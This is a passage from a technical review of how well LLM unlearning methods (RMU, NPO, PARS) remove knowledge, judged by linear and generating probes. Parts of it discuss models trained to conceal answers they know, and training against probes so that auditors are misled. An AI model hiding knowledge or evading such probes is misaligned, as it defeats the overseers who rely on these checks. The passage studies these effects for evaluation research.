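RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions the most, to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But the generating probe recovered more from RMU than from SimNPO or NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that a method can do well on a multiple-choice test by disturbing the ranking of a few options at one position, while leaving the rest of the hidden states readable.

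The two probes also measure different things. A four-way probe can find the right letter only from a state in which the model has already compared the fact with the options. RMU's "junk" vector could disrupt that comparison and leave the fact itself intact. With a generating probe, the answer is given in words, so the model doesn't have to match the fact to a letter.

Geometry may also contribute. A linear probe can ignore a vector that is the same for every question, but rescaling in later layers would shrink the differences between answers, as with LUNAR's shift. If the amount of junk also varies between questions, a probe trained on few examples may not learn to ignore it.

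Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, obtained a similarly clean result with a different linear probe. It reads the hidden state at the end of each option and measures how far that state lies along the average difference between right and wrong options. If $x_{q,j}$ is the state for option $j$ of question $q$, $c$ the right option and $k$ the number of options, that direction is

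$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\Big(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j}\Big)$$

where $K$ is a set of questions the model knows. On WMDP, the probe's accuracy for Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after RMU, close to the 0.35 it reached on questions the model had never known. For models trained to hide answers they knew, it stayed at 0.85 or above in most tests. Dingeto concludes that the probe can distinguish concealment from erasure.

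The earlier patching experiments contradict this for RMU, since removing a single direction restored much of the lost accuracy. duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, found the same in Gemma-2-2B, where removing the direction restored 74.2% of the lost accuracy in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. A random direction of the same length restored almost nothing. The RMU model's junk direction also consisted partly of features for infectious diseases and medical imaging, so the model still detected the subject that unlearning was meant to remove.

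A linear probe's near-chance accuracy is weak evidence that RMU has removed knowledge, because a probe that generates text can still recover it. The two probes differ in question format, size, training data and scoring, so it is unclear which difference explains the generating probe's success. Training both kinds of probe on the same hidden states would separate these explanations.

### What the final layer cannot see

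Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a theorem about how a model's output can hide what its hidden state contains. Let $C$ be the prompt and the answer so far, $R$ the last hidden state, $Z$ the token the model produces, and $S$ the meaning of the right answer. The output layer computes the logits $WR + b$. Its sensitivity to a direction $v$ is

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\big|(Wv)_i - \lambda\big|$$

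The quantity $\varepsilon$ is half the gap between the largest and smallest changes that a step of length 1 along $v$ makes to the logits. If every logit changes by the same amount, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the probabilities don't change.

The theorem gives an upper limit on what the output reveals and a lower limit on what the hidden state contains:

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

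Here $I$ is mutual information, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ of the states whose answer is $S$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance around that average. $N$ is the entropy power, which measures how widely a continuous quantity is spread. The first limit depends on the output layer through $\varepsilon$, but the second does not. The hidden state may therefore encode information along a direction even when the output layer barely responds to that direction and so reveals little of the information.

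A vocabulary of two tokens, "Lisbon" and "Oslo", illustrates this. Suppose the hidden state has a coordinate $s$ that is 1 for author X and −1 for author Y, and that both authors are equally common. The table compares three output layers, with information measured in nats. 0.693 nats is enough to tell the two cities apart.

| Change in the two logits per unit of $s$ | $\varepsilon$ | P("Lisbon") for X | P("Lisbon") for Y | Information in the output | Limit $\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$ |
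|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.676 | 9 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the last output layer, the model does no better than chance at choosing between the cities. But $s$ is still 1 or −1, so a probe can read the birthplace from it every time.

However, the theorem's formal assumptions don't fit a language model. The proof treats everything in the hidden state other than $\mu_S$ as random noise that is independent of both the prompt and the answer, and requires the noise along $v$ to have a variance $\tau^2$ above zero. But the paper also defines the hidden state as a fixed function of the prompt, $R = f(C)$, so the prompt and the answer together fully determine the noise. It can then be independent of them only if it never varies, which contradicts the requirement that $\tau^2$ be above zero.

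The limit on the output has a related flaw. It measures how much information $Z$ adds about the answer once the prompt is known. In this setup, the model's token depends on the right answer only through the prompt, so $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is zero for every model, including one that always answers correctly.

We can repair much of the argument by assuming only that the noise is independent of the answer, and by using $I(S;Z)$, measured across prompts as in the table, for the output limit. The noise is then the variation between prompts that share an answer, such as differences in wording, and a fixed function can produce it. The same proof works only if no direction other than $v$ carries information about the answer, which is unlikely in a large model. The lower limit also needs $\mu_S$ to vary continuously. With two cities, the entropy power of $\mu_S$ is zero, so the formula gives no useful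 lower limit even though $s$ identifies the city exactly.

The two-token example demonstrates the main idea without the theorem. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found a practical case in image classifiers, where changing only the final classifier made accuracy on the forgotten class negligible but preserved accuracy on the others. They also report that linear probes on the features recovered close to the original accuracy after many existing unlearning methods.

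Redirection to a refusal lowers leakage in a way that the theorem doesn't describe. In the two-dimensional example, the final layer remains just as sensitive to the birthplace coordinate, with $\varepsilon$ still equal to 3, but the city names become improbable because "I don't know" takes most of the probability.

### Training against the probes

The remedy in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* is Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression, or PARS. It trains probes at several layers to predict the forget-set text, while training the model to make their predictions worse:

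$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is ordinary training on the retain set, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the total loss of the best probes, $\phi^*$, at the chosen layers $L_p$. The minus sign rewards the model for raising the probes' loss. This added about two hours to training.

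The table gives output scores before and after relearning, which consisted of 75 training steps on part of the forget set. It also gives leak@64, based on 64 sampled replies. Lower scores mean less leakage.

| Benchmark | Method | Before relearning | leak@64 | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – |
| | NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 |
| | SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 |
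| | RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 |
| | PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 |
| MUSE news, verbatim text | Original | 56.3 | 96.4 | – |
| | NPO | 0.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 |
| | SAM | 0.0 | 83.3 | 41.3 |
| | PARS | 0.9 | 80.6 | 26.8 |

PARS has the lowest leak@64 on both benchmarks, but only by 2 to 3 points. Its clearest advantage is on verbatim news text after relearning. On questions about the same articles, it scored 45.3 after relearning, compared with 50.1 for both NPO and SAM. On TOFU, it no longer led NPO after relearning.

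These gains are much smaller than Reisizadeh and colleagues claim. They write that PARS forgets TOFU perfectly and cuts leak@64 by 82.7%, but the table shows a score of 13.0 and a cut of 13% from the original model. They also report reductions of 61% in verbatim recall and 19% in question answering after relearning, relative to SAM, but their figures give 35% and 10%.

In the stag party example, the PARS model answered "2012", and the probe on its layer 28 produced "2 Silicon Valley techies". The paper counts the probe's output as genuine erasure. But PARS had trained the model against probes at that layer, so the garbled output may mean that training disturbed the hidden state without removing the year.

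Rupa and Andy (2026) show in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* how training against a probe can mislead an auditor. They trained Pythia-70M so that a probe could no longer distinguish memorized texts from paraphrases. A fresh probe at the deepest layer then had an accuracy of zero on held-out texts. Reversing its predictions made them all correct, so the hidden states still contained the information. Probes that averaged hidden states over all positions, rather than reading only the last, also scored 0.914 to 0.955 at three middle layers. A fair test of PARS would likewise use new probes that differ from the ones it trained against.

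### When a probe finds too much

A probe can answer a held-out question correctly without decoding a forgotten fact. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a random 80/20 split would put about 16 of each author's questions in the training set. If one of those answers mentions the author's genre, the probe can use it to answer a held-out question about the same author's books. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't describe splitting the questions by author. The probe might also learn that authors with Japanese names tend to be born in Japan.

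Training a probe on random labels shows how much of its score comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5.

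The random labels in that experiment stayed the same when a word recurred in the test data, so a probe could score well by memorizing them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that such a control is unnecessary if no item appears in both training and test data. In unlearning, that would mean splitting the data by author. Shuffling the training answers would still show how often the probe succeeds just by giving common answers in the usual phrasing.

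A more informative test would train the same kind of probe on the hidden states of a retrained reference, with the same training and test questions. That probe could also use overlapping questions, national patterns in names and anything the model learned in pretraining, such as the year of the civil partnership. Only the amount by which the unlearned model's probe does better would be evidence of surviving forget-set knowledge. A baseline matters even for a network that has learned nothing. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on images of handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

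Reisizadeh and colleagues compared their unlearned models with the original but used neither a retrained reference nor shuffled labels. Their probes show that answers can be recovered from the hidden states with some training, but not how much of that recovery is due to failed unlearning.

Information can also be present in a hidden state without affecting the model's answers. At one layer, Rupa and Andy removed the direction their probe used to recognize memorized text. The probe's advantage over a control at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts, and the probability of each token fell by at most about 11%. A causal test can help show whether a direction affects answers. When Dingeto added a probe's direction to a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

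### When a probe finds too little

A linear probe also misses facts that are encoded only in nonlinear combinations of coordinates. Suppose Lisbon corresponds to the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Oslo to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the cities, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four states right. The product of the two coordinates identifies the city, since it is 1 for Lisbon and −1 for Oslo. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a model trained on the board game Othello and found that nonlinear probes were significantly more accurate than linear probes on the same hidden states.

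*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for more complex probes, since a simple one may lead researchers to underestimate what a model has learned. But a more complex probe can also more easily learn the task itself, which makes the reference model more important. The choice of position matters too, because Author X's birthplace may be readable at the end of the author's name but not at the end of the question, especially if the model now declines to answer.

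Unlike Reisizadeh and colleagues, Rupa and Andy tested a model trained to refuse. They trained Pythia-70M to reply "I don't know" when prompted with memorized texts. Their probe's accuracy at the deepest layer was 0.929 before and after this training. This fits the idea that a refusal leaves earlier knowledge readable, but the evidence is weak. When they shuffled the labels, the highest accuracy across five layers reached 0.929 in about one trial in twenty. The probe also detects only whether a text is memorized and doesn't recover its contents.
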